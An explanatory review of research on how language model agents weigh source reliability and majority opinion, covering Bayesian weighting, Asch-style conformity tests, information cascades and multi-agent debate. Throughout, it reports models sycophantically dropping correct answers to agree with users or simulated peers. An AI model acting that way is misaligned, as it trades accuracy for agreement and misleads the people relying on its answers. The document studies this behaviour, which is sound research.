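# How language model agents weigh source reliability and majority opinion when evidence conflicts

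## How much weight a source or a majority deserves

A language model agent is a language model that gathers information or acts over several steps, alone or with other models. Agents get reports from web pages, software tools, people and other agents, and these reports often disagree. The agent then has to decide how much weight to give each report, usually without being able to check which is true. That decision should depend on the source's track record, the quality of its evidence and how many other sources agree with it. In practice, it also depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as a page's position in search results.

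Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several Claude models research a topic together. Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that produce pages designed to rank high in search results, over authoritative but lower-ranked sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic reported that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped.

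Suppose such an agent finds three content-farm pages that give one answer and a single academic PDF that gives another. It might side with the three pages because there are three of them. It might also side with them because it takes a high search rank as a mark of quality, in which case one page would have been enough. These are different mistakes, and they correspond to two separate hypotheses about language model agents:

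- Agents give too little weight to minority evidence, meaning evidence or an answer that only one or a few of the sources supply.
- Agents give too much weight to sources that do not deserve it.

An agent could have either fault without the other. It might know exactly how reliable each source is but still go wrong by counting how many support each answer, or ignore those counts and still trust an unreliable page. Both hypotheses also assume there is a right amount of weight to give a source or a majority, which can be calculated for simple questions.

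### The Bayesian benchmark

When a question has two possible answers, A and B, and there is no prior reason to favour either, the odds start at 1 to 1. A source's reliability, r, is the probability that its report is correct, assumed here to be the same whichever answer is true. The source therefore reports A with probability r if A is true and 1 − r if B is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, so after a single report of A, the odds in favour of A are r/(1 − r) to 1. That is 9 to 1 for a source that is right 90% of the time, and still 1 to 1 for a source that is right half the time.

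Further sources multiply the odds again if their reports are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the truth is given. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source has a fixed weight equal to its log-odds of being right, ln(r/(1 − r)). This weight is 2.20 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and 0.41 at 60%. The best rule adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving that this rule is optimal when the sources are independent and their reliabilities are known.

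Suppose one source that is right 90% of the time reports A, while three others report B. Whether A or B is more likely depends on how reliable the three are and whether they are independent of each other.

| The three sources that report B | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 9 ÷ (1.5)³ = 2.67 | 73% |
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 9 ÷ (7/3)³ = 0.71 | 41% |
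| Copies of one original that is right 70% of the time | 9 ÷ (7/3) = 3.86 | 79% |

The count is three to one against A in every case. An agent that follows the majority picks the less likely answer when the three sources are weak or copied, and one that follows the best source does so when the three are independent and each is right 70% of the time. With independent sources, the two answers are equally likely when each of the three is right about 67.5% of the time. An agent that cannot tell a 60% source from a 70% source therefore cannot tell which answer is more likely, even if its arithmetic is correct.

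*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies when simpler rules can replace a weighted vote for combining the answers of several language models. A plain majority vote is optimal when all the models are equally accurate. The weighted vote beats any single model unless that model's weight is at least as large as the weights of all the others combined. In the example, the better source has a weight of 2.20. Three sources that are 60% accurate have a combined weight of 1.22, so they can never outvote it, but three that are 70% accurate have a combined weight of 2.54 and can outvote it when they all agree.

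Their result also covers questions with more than two options. With K options the weight becomes ln((K − 1)r/(1 − r)), because independent sources rarely pick the same wrong option by chance. In the 60% example, having four options reverses the outcome, giving B a probability of 76% and A only 22%. This matters for interpreting experiments on language models, many of which use multiple-choice questions. However, much of the extra weight for agreement disappears if the sources aren't independent, for example if the three sources supporting B all tend to pick the same tempting wrong option.

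The general case for trusting a majority depends mostly on its members being independent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) restates Condorcet's 1785 result that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong by some fixed margin, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes the opposite extreme, in which everyone votes alike. The majority is then exactly as likely to be right as a single voter, however many voters there are.

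Most real groups of sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies of each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to when each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the three reports count as three. They count as 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as 1.27 at 0.6, and as one if the reports are exact copies. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 removes about two thirds of what the second and third reports would have added.

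All of this assumes that r is known. The obvious way to estimate it is from a track record of the source's earlier reports, checked against the truth, but an agent reading a web page for the first time seldom has one. A common substitute is to judge the source by how well it agrees with what one already believes. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) studied this in people. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and then revised their answer. Only half of them learned whether they had been right, but those without feedback could still tell better advisers from worse ones.

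A judge can rank advisers by how often they agree with the judge's own answers. On two-option questions, two independent observers who are right with probabilities a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A judge who is right 70% of the time will therefore agree with a 90% accurate adviser 66% of the time and with a 60% accurate adviser 54% of the time. The gap in agreement is smaller than the gap in accuracy, but the better adviser still ranks higher. The ranking becomes unreliable when adviser and judge share biases, because their shared mistakes count as agreement and make the adviser look more accurate than it is. This could plausibly happen with two language models that had similar training.

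### Informational and normative influence

People also follow groups for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which a person takes others' answers as evidence about the world, from normative influence, in which a person goes along to agree or be accepted. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) cites Deutsch and Gerard (1955) for the distinction. Solomon Asch ran the standard human experiment on conformity in the 1950s, and nearly every study of conformity in language models refers to it.

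Asch asked his subjects to say which of three lines matched a reference line. Six to eight confederates of the experimenter called out their answers, and the one real subject answered next to last. On the critical trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials, and that a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications found an average of 25%. Franzen and Mader's own replication in Bern, with five confederates per group, found 33%.

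The human reference point of roughly one third is a share of answers, not of people. *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that participants gave way to the majority in about 32% of critical answers on average and answered independently in the other 68%, but that about 75% of participants gave way at least once.

Asch's result alone does not show whether people conformed to fit in or because they took the majority's answers as evidence. Paying people for correct answers should weaken the wish to fit in. When Franzen and Mader did this, the error rate fell to 25%, but most of the effect remained. They also describe an earlier study by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, in which payment cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. The rise is hard to explain if people conform only to be liked, but it makes sense if people who are unsure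 rely more on others' answers when they have a stake in being right. The Baron study was small, and Franzen and Mader call the evidence on incentives inconclusive.

The effect of a single ally, however, is hard to explain by vote counting alone. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites Asch's finding that one correct peer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, and *Rethinking conformity and imitation* similarly reports that participants dissented 95% of the time once the group was no longer unanimous. Under the benchmark, a dissenter of ordinary reliability cancels only one opposing vote. Such a steep drop in conformity is easier to explain if people had been reluctant to be the only one to disagree.

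Bajaj and Tiganj note that language models face no embarrassment or social cost in such experiments, so any conformity must come from something like learned rules of thumb or an implicit estimate of who is reliable. For a model, normative influence can therefore only mean a pattern of behaviour, such as giving different answers depending on who will see them, even when the evidence is the same.

Conformity, a change of answer toward that of a group, can also be the right response. If seven independent peers, each right 60% of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, their agreement favors that answer by odds of about 17 to 1. A model that disagrees, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, should switch to their answer if it is right 90% of the time on such questions (odds of 9 to 1), but should narrowly favor its own if it is right 95% of the time (19 to 1).

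### Sycophancy toward users and deference to peers

Sycophancy means agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy. Most research on it concerns agreement with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. Group sycophancy is the same behaviour toward peers, the other agents or simulated participants whose answers a model sees before it gives its own.

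Deference to users and deference to peer agents need separate treatment because a user is both a source of claims and the audience for the answer, and developers typically train models to seek users' approval. A peer in an experiment usually only supplies a claim. Evidence that models flatter users therefore doesn't establish that they flatter other agents, even if their answers change in the same way.

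Experimenters can also unintentionally mix deference to a source with deference to the user. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, compares a prompt in which an unnamed third party predicts an outcome with one in which the user does. It treats even the third-party version as mildly sycophantic, since a user who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting at their own. In Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts, the user says, "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". A model that then answers "no" may be deferring to the experts or to the user who cited them.

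Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct. Good evidence can point to a wrong answer, and sometimes an unsupported assertion is true. By this standard, a model that follows a well-supported but false report gets the answer wrong but is not at fault for following the report.

### What each measurement can show

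An accuracy score measures how often the agent is right, which is what a user cares about, but it reveals little about how the agent weights its sources. In the example of the 90% source and the three independent 70% sources, following the best source alone gives 90% accuracy over many yes-or-no questions. The optimal weighted vote gives 91%, because it reaches the opposite answer only when the other three all disagree with the best source, which is rare. An experimenter would need thousands of questions to detect that difference in accuracy.

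How often an agent changes its answer shows how easily others sway it, but a low rate can reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Soffer and colleagues, for instance, measured the share of trials in which a model abandons the answer it gave alone for the specific wrong answer its peers endorse, and found an average of 13.3% across 12 open-weight models. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct. Sonnet 5 yielded too readily to users, but it also distinguished more between a user's bare opinion and a trustworthy source.

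Bajaj and Tiganj made the group's unanimous answer right in exactly half the trials, however the group was labeled, so across the experiment the answers of nine "experts" carried no information. The model could not have detected this. Its deference to experts shows that the label affects its answers, but the experiment does not establish whether that much deference was justified.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how much weight a model gives a source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a Source Preference Index, (ŷ − c)/(a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the estimate from the source of interest and c is the average of the other sources' estimates. If that source gives 200, the others average 100 and the model answers 130, the index is 0.3. Without a known right value, researchers cannot tell from the index whether 0.3 was too much.

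A matched contrast isolates the cause of a choice by changing one feature, keeping everything else fixed and recording how the answers shift. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) swapped the track records of two conflicting sources and measured the change in how often a model chose the answer of the source that gained the better record. The effect ranged from 0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B to 100 for GPT-6 Sol. The paper assigns no correct answer to these choices, so the contrast shows whether a model is sensitive to track records but not how sensitive it should be. A forced choice also can't show how strongly a model favors the better source, because a model with a slight preference and one that trusts the source blindly will both switch every time.

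The only direct way to tell whether a model gives a source too much or too little weight is to compare the model's stated probability with the exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives for the evidence shown. In the example with three 60% sources, the posterior for A is 73%. A model that answers "A, 90%" has ignored the three sources, and one that answers "A, 55%" has given them too much weight or the better source too little. An accuracy score would mark both answers as correct. *BASIL* applies this comparison to users' opinions. It measures how far an opinion shifts a model's stated probability and checks whether the shift increases the model's error relative to Bayes' rule.

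Shao and colleagues ran the comparison on reports with known reliability and dependence. They told four models to count each source only once, a common remedy for repeated reports. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the exact posterior. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases and moved closer, so ranking the models by how often they followed the instruction would have put them in the wrong order.

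Shao and colleagues could compute the right answer because their prompts stated every reliability and correlation, but this makes their setup artificial. Nobody can state those values for a content farm and an academic PDF, so anyone who claims that an agent on the open web misplaced its trust must also argue for how much weight the sources deserved.

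## How often models adopt the majority's answer

Most tests of conformity ask a model a question on its own, ask it again after showing it the answers of several simulated peers, and count how often its answer changes. One of the first systematic studies was Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 under five protocols:

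- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six peers all give the right answer first.
- **Wrong Guidance:** six peers all give the same wrong answer first.
- **Trust:** the model sees five earlier rounds in which the peers were right, then a final question on which they are all wrong.
- **Doubt:** the peers were wrong in the earlier rounds and are all right on the final question.

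Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were right, so it can only judge the peers' track record by answering the same questions itself.

The conformity rate is the share of questions the model gets right alone but wrong under a given protocol. For Correct Guidance, Weng and colleagues instead use the share of questions the model gets wrong alone but right after seeing the peers' answers. The independence rate is the share of questions the model gets right alone that it also gets right under both Trust and Doubt.

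| Conformity rate (%) | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Qwen2-7B adopted the answer of almost any unanimous group, whether or not the group was right. Most of the larger models were more selective. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its wrong answers when the group was right but abandoned only 28.9% of its right answers when the group was wrong. Presumably its confidence was lower in the answers it got wrong, so it changed them more readily.

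Among the largest models of the five series tested, the conformity rate averaged 23.5% under the Wrong Guidance protocol, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Calling the Doubt figure conformity is misleading, because it reflects distrust of the group. The peers' final answer in that protocol is right, so a model that gets the question wrong has rejected the answer of all six peers as well as the one it gave alone. Llama3.1-70B gave up a right answer only 9.2% of the time under Wrong Guidance, when a group with no history was wrong, but 73.5% of the time under Doubt, when a group with a bad history was right.

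Whether these changes were errors depends on the protocol. Under Wrong Guidance, the model knows nothing about its peers' reliability, so its answers can't be compared with an exact posterior, and the rate measures only how often they changed. Under Trust, following the group was often the right response to the evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate reliability, gives a peer with five right answers out of five a 6/7, or 86%, chance of being right on the next question. If the model recognised those five answers as right, and is itself right less than 86% of the time on such questions, it should follow even one such peer. Consistent with this benchmark, GPT-4o's rate rose from 24.4% under Wrong Guidance to 37.9% under Trust, and Llama3-70B's rose from 14.7% to 44.4%. Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-27B, however, followed the group less after the good record than with no record.

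The Doubt results look more like errors. The same rule gives a source that has been wrong five times out of five a 1/7 (14%) chance of being right. On a question with four options, a report from such a source halves the odds of the answer it supports. Six independent reports would cut the odds by a factor of 64, but peers that all chose the same wrong option five times in a row are not really independent, so their reports should count as little more than one. A model that was more than 40% sure of its answer should therefore have kept it. Rejecting whatever the peers say does make sense if the model concludes that they are giving wrong answers on purpose.

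### Majority size, earlier rounds and the models' explanations

Weng and colleagues also found that increasing the number of earlier rounds from one to five raised Llama3-70B's conformity rate under Trust from 33.9% to 44.4% and lowered its independence rate from 35.1% to 28.6%. They suggest that longer interaction may impair independent thinking. But five right answers are better evidence of reliability than one, so a model that weighs track records properly should also conform more after five rounds.

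The size of the majority had a larger effect. Weng and colleagues kept six peers but had some dissent, and gave the dissenters the opposite record to the majority in the earlier rounds. When the majority shrank from six to three, Llama3-70B's rate under Doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, with a sharp change between six and five. This is odd by the benchmark's logic, because the three dissenters had been right before and now supported a wrong answer. A model that tracked each peer's record should have moved further towards that answer. Llama3-70B was apparently reacting to the group as a whole.

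Qwen2-72B did the reverse under Trust. When one of the six peers gave the right answer, the model's rate of wrong answers rose from about 30% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse. Another possible explanation is that the dissenter had been wrong in every earlier round, so Qwen2-72B treated the dissenter's support for an answer as a reason to avoid that answer.

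In 514 cases where Llama3-70B or Qwen2-72B had changed its answer in one of these ways, Weng and colleagues asked the model why it chose its answer, what it thought of the others' answers and what it would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B admitted being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and in 129 of those it chose a different answer when asked again. Qwen2-72B admitted it in 7 of 260 cases, and in 222 it denied any influence and kept its answer. The experimenters selected these cases because the answer had changed once the peers were present, so Qwen2-72B's denials are poor evidence about why its original answer changed. Llama3-70B's admissions aren't much better evidence, since asking a model about the others' answers encourages it to mention them.

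### Confidence in the first answer

If a model weighs its own answer against the group's, it should give way more often when it is less sure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested this on four small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B). For questions with a right answer, they kept only those the model had answered correctly alone, then placed it last in a dialogue in which one to nine other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Conformity grew with the number of participants. When the participants instead gave random wrong answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly fell, so the conformity came from the participants' agreement and not just from the presence of other answers in the prompt.

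For multiple-choice questions, Zhu and colleagues measured a model's initial confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer before it saw anyone else's. Initial confidence was higher on questions where the model never conformed, at any group size, than on questions where it conformed at least once (p < 0.001). Llama-3-8B also tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions.

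*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, although the disagreement came from a user instead of peers. On average, models switched answers 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when uncertain than when certain, depending on the dataset. For GPT-5.4, the difference was about 16 points on two sets of exam questions.

All of this fits the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues' results show that confidence limits conformity, but not whether it limits conformity enough. Every switch to the group's answer in their objective tests lowered accuracy, because the researchers had removed the questions on which the group could have helped. They also didn't state how reliable the participants were.

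Their test of tone comes closer to showing a fault. The models conformed more to participants who sounded sure ("I am sure it is Kings") than to those who simply gave their opinion ("I think it is Kings"). When participants sounded hesitant ("I guess it's Kings"), Gemma2 and Llama-3 conformed less, as one would hope, but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more. There is no obvious reason why a hesitant answer should count for more than a plain opinion.

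### Repeated sampling of frontier models

Asking a model each question only once misses most of a group's effect on its answers. If a group raises the chance of an answer from 5% to 45%, the model's most likely answer stays the same, and an experimenter who asks once will probably see no change. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore asked each question 100 times with no peers and 100 times for each group size, and compared the distributions of answers. They tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

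The models filled the blank in ten sentences written in the style of an American college-entrance test. Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times, and words it wrote at least 5 times counted as preferred. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at near, medium and far distances in meaning from its favourite word. The main questions offered the model two of these words and two fillers, sometimes after 1, 2, 5 or 10 "other participants" had all chosen whichever word of the pair the model chose less often when answering alone. The conformity shift is the resulting rise, in percentage points, in how often the model chose that word.

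With ten participants, models shifted toward the group's word by an average of 49 points when it was one of the model's preferred words but not its favourite. The average shift was 30 points for a near word the model had never written, 24 for a medium word and 0 for a far word. For preferred words, the shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model moved more than 2 points on average toward a far word at any group size.

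One sentence describes how a student feels on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone and could choose "anxiety" or "unease", it never chose "unease". It chose "unease" 60% of the time after one participant did, 96% of the time after two did, and every time after five did. It never chose "excitement", even after ten participants did.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call a model's shifts toward words it preferred "informational" and its shifts toward words it had not written "normative", though they don't claim that models feel social pressure. The labels still seem doubtful, because a near-synonym that a model happens not to write in 100 attempts can be a good answer, and a group's choice of it is some evidence that it fits.

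The average shift grew up to five participants and then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Part of this plateau could be a ceiling effect, since a share that has reached 100% cannot rise further. But additional participants also had diminishing effects well below 100% when GPT-6 Luna chose between "composed" and "calm" for a surgeon in a chaotic emergency room. Its share for "calm" rose from 18% alone to 58% with one participant, 77% with both two and five, and 90% with ten. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the first participant multiplied the odds of "calm" by about 6. Ten independent reports of that strength would have multiplied the odds by nearly 100 million, but the ten participants together multiplied them by 41.

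This is a sensible way to treat ten people whose opinions overlap heavily, but a fall in how often the model adopts their answer is harder to defend. On a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Sol never chose "indiscriminate" when answering alone, but chose it 64% of the time after two participants did and 29% of the time after ten did. Extra agreement from sources that are better than chance should never make an answer less likely. The participants' answers were staged in this experiment, and perhaps the model treated ten identical ones as suspect.

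Most of these sentences have no single right answer, and the participants had no track record, so switching to the group's answer cannot be counted as an error. The lack of movement toward far words is reassuring, but it covers only cases where the group's word clearly changed the sentence's meaning. On a hard factual question, a wrong answer can look as plausible as "unease" does here.

### Consensus between arbitrary options

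De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a choice with no right answer. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two arbitrary opinions, "k" or "z", with half starting on each side. They used letters because models strongly preferred "yes" to "no" whatever the others chose. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others with their current opinions and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree, although the prompt called the others "your friends". Each agent updated its opinion about ten times.

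Groups of Claude 3 Opus and groups of GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To describe the difference, De Marzo and colleagues define the average opinion m as the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group N. For nine of the ten models tested at this group size, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

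P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The majority force, β, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. A model with β = 0 picks at random. At β = 2, it joins a 60% majority 69% of the time and an 80% majority 92% of the time.

A group reaches full consensus only if its agents follow the majority strongly enough to make defections rare. Once everyone agrees, each agent that updates still picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents produces about N·e^(−2β) defections per round. De Marzo and colleagues derive a threshold of ½ ln N, which β must exceed for defections to become rare. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each model had a critical group size beyond which it could not realistically reach consensus. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.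 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested.

Under the formula, the log-odds of choosing the first option equal 2βm. If a model treated every agent's choice as independent evidence of equal weight, the log-odds would depend on the size of the lead in votes, and β would grow in proportion to N. Instead, β fell as N grew, so the models were not adding up votes the way the benchmark adds up independent reports. Neither answer was wrong, however, because no fact made "k" better than "z". If agents only need to settle on a common choice, following the majority is a good way to do it.

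Following the majority is more harmful when one option is better. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a press report on this research, describes two follow-up preprints by overlapping teams. In one, models working alone answered simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a reference line, correctly 100% of the time, but they began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen them. This is the clearest case of an error, because a model that is always right on a type of question has nothing to learn from people who are sometimes wrong, however many of them there are. To avoid the error, the model would need to know how accurate it is, which is a reasonable expectation on a task this easy.

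In the other preprint, nine models chose between opposing positions on topics such as environmental policy. Populations of 50 agents could settle on a position that most of them would have rejected individually, because early interactions had produced a majority for it. A few agents programmed never to change position could also move the rest to their position, and the rest kept it after the researchers removed those few.

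### Information cascades

Groups can get stuck on a wrong answer even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose several people take turns choosing between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each person gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them.

1. The first person has only a signal and follows it. Say it points to A.
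2. The second person can infer the first signal from the first choice. If the second signal also points to A, the second person chooses A. If it points to B, the two signals cancel, and we can assume that the person follows their own. Either way, the second choice reveals the second signal.
3. The third person sees two choices of A and infers two signals for A, which give odds of (7/3)² = 5.4 to 1. If the third signal points to B, the odds fall to 7/3, or 2.3 to 1, and A is still the better choice with a probability of 70%.

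The third person therefore chooses A regardless of their own signal. The fourth person learns nothing new from this choice, so they are in the same position as the third and also choose A, as does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade, and it may lead a thousand people to agree based on only two signals.

People in an information cascade are right to ignore their own signal, because the cascade settles on the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who relies on their signal alone. But the group does worse than it could, since a majority vote among a thousand people who each followed their own signal would almost certainly be correct. A model that sets aside its own evidence and adopts the majority's answer may therefore be reasoning well, but its answer gives no new evidence to anyone who chooses after it.

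*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. A rational agent follows its private signal as long as b, the probability of A given all the earlier choices, lies between 1 − q and q, where q is the signal's reliability. Otherwise it follows the crowd. In the example, q is 70% and b is 84% after two choices of A, so the agent follows the crowd.

The researchers then had a language model play the decision makers. Each agent saw earlier buyers' decisions and a message from an advisor, then decided whether to buy a car that was equally likely to be good or bad. To compare the agents with Bayes' rule, the researchers gave the model a prior belief and a new signal and asked for its updated probability. The model underreacted to signals that agreed with its prior and overreacted to signals that contradicted it. An agent that overreacts to a contrary signal will still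 act on it when a Bayesian would follow the crowd, so it needs a stronger public belief before it joins a cascade. The stated probabilities seem to have been genuine, because the model usually bought when it put the chance of a good car above 50% and declined otherwise.

Judged against the benchmark, the model gave the crowd too little weight when its own signal disagreed. Researchers who study conformity warn about the opposite error. Arghal and colleagues tested only EXAONE Deep 32B, which LG released in 2025, so the result may not hold for other models.

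Both sets of results could be true of the same model. A model that switches to the group's answer 25% of the time appears conformist, but it gives the group too little weight if the evidence justified switching 60% of the time.

The experiments also differ in whether the group supplies the prior or the new evidence. In an Asch-style test, the model's prior comes from its training, and the group's answers contradict it. In the car experiment, the crowd's decisions form the prior, and the advisor's message is the new evidence. A model that overreacts to evidence against its current belief would appear to follow the group too often in the first case and too rarely in the second. A model that favors the most recent evidence would show the same pattern, because the last evidence before the answer was the peers' choices in the Asch-style test and the advisor's message in the car experiment. The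 advisor also wrote up to 100 words about the car, tailored to the buyer, while the crowd provided only a list of decisions.

None of these experiments can separate the explanations. Doing so would require a test in which the same evidence comes once from the group and once from the model's private signal, with the order and amount of text held fixed.

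## Whether sycophancy toward the group explains conformity

There are at least three reasons why a model might switch to its peers' answer:

- **Agreement:** the model tries to agree with the group (group sycophancy, the counterpart of normative influence in people).
- **Evidence:** the model takes the peers' answers as information about the question (informational influence).
- **Presence:** the model becomes more likely to give an answer just because that answer appears in the prompt, whatever its origin.

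A conformity rate doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all of them predict the same change of answer. But they predict different results when an experimenter changes the set-up.

| Change to the experiment | Agreement | Evidence | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer but remove the speakers | Conformity mostly disappears | Conformity persists if the text still looks informative | Conformity persists |
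| Hide the model's answer from its peers | Conformity falls | No change | No change |
| Say that the peers know more about the question | No change | Conformity rises | No change |
| Describe the answer as random text | Conformity mostly disappears | Conformity mostly disappears | Conformity persists |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### The case for sycophancy

The case that sycophancy explains conformity comes mainly from multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again over several rounds. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. A debater is sycophantic if it drops a correct answer to agree with another agent's wrong one. A judge, the agent that reads the debate and picks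 an answer, is sycophantic if it repeats a polished or confident argument without assessing it.

They ran five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and measured three things:

- **Disagreement collapse rate:** of the debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right, the share that do not end with every agent right (or, if there is a judge, with the judge right).
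- **Negative agreement rate:** how often an agent gives up a right answer during a disagreement.
- **Sycophancy score:** a rating from 0 to 100, by GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning for itself.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, two copies of Llama debating each other had a collapse rate of 86% without a judge and 41% with one. Without a judge, they answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 85.0% for Llama alone. Debaters with higher sycophancy scores gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between sycophancy score and collapse rate was 0.64.

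These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because the measures overlap. The instructions to GPT-5-mini define sycophancy partly as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning, so an agent that swaps its right answer for a peer's with little argument will score high almost by definition. An agent that took the peer's answer as good evidence might write the same reply. Separately, the collapse rate counts a debate that ends in continued disagreement as a collapse, so two debaters that never changed their minds would score 100%, although neither is sycophantic.

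Yao and colleagues also changed the agents' agreeableness directly, which is better evidence. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who values harmony over accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama agents scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. The largest gap in any setting was 5.9 points. In several settings, the best combination mixed the two personalities, and changing the judge's personality made little difference.

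Agents told to be agreeable become less accurate, but agreeableness may not be why agents fail without that instruction. Without any personality prompt, the Qwen–Llama pair was right 81.0% of the time, 4.5 points below Qwen alone. The best of 81 personality combinations recovered about one of those points. For two copies of Qwen, the best combination recovered 0.3 of the 1.9 points lost. Unless the troublemaker prompt failed to make the agents less agreeable, most of the loss had a cause other than agreeableness.

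### Three ways a debate can fail

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with two controls. Teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B worked for three rounds on hard maths problems and exam questions. In a debate, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction control, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. In the noise control, each agent saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone causes the harm.

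| Team accuracy (%) | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral, maths | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama, maths | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, exam questions | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral, exam questions | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama, exam questions | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never beat self-correction, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, however, the differences between the two were not statistically significant.

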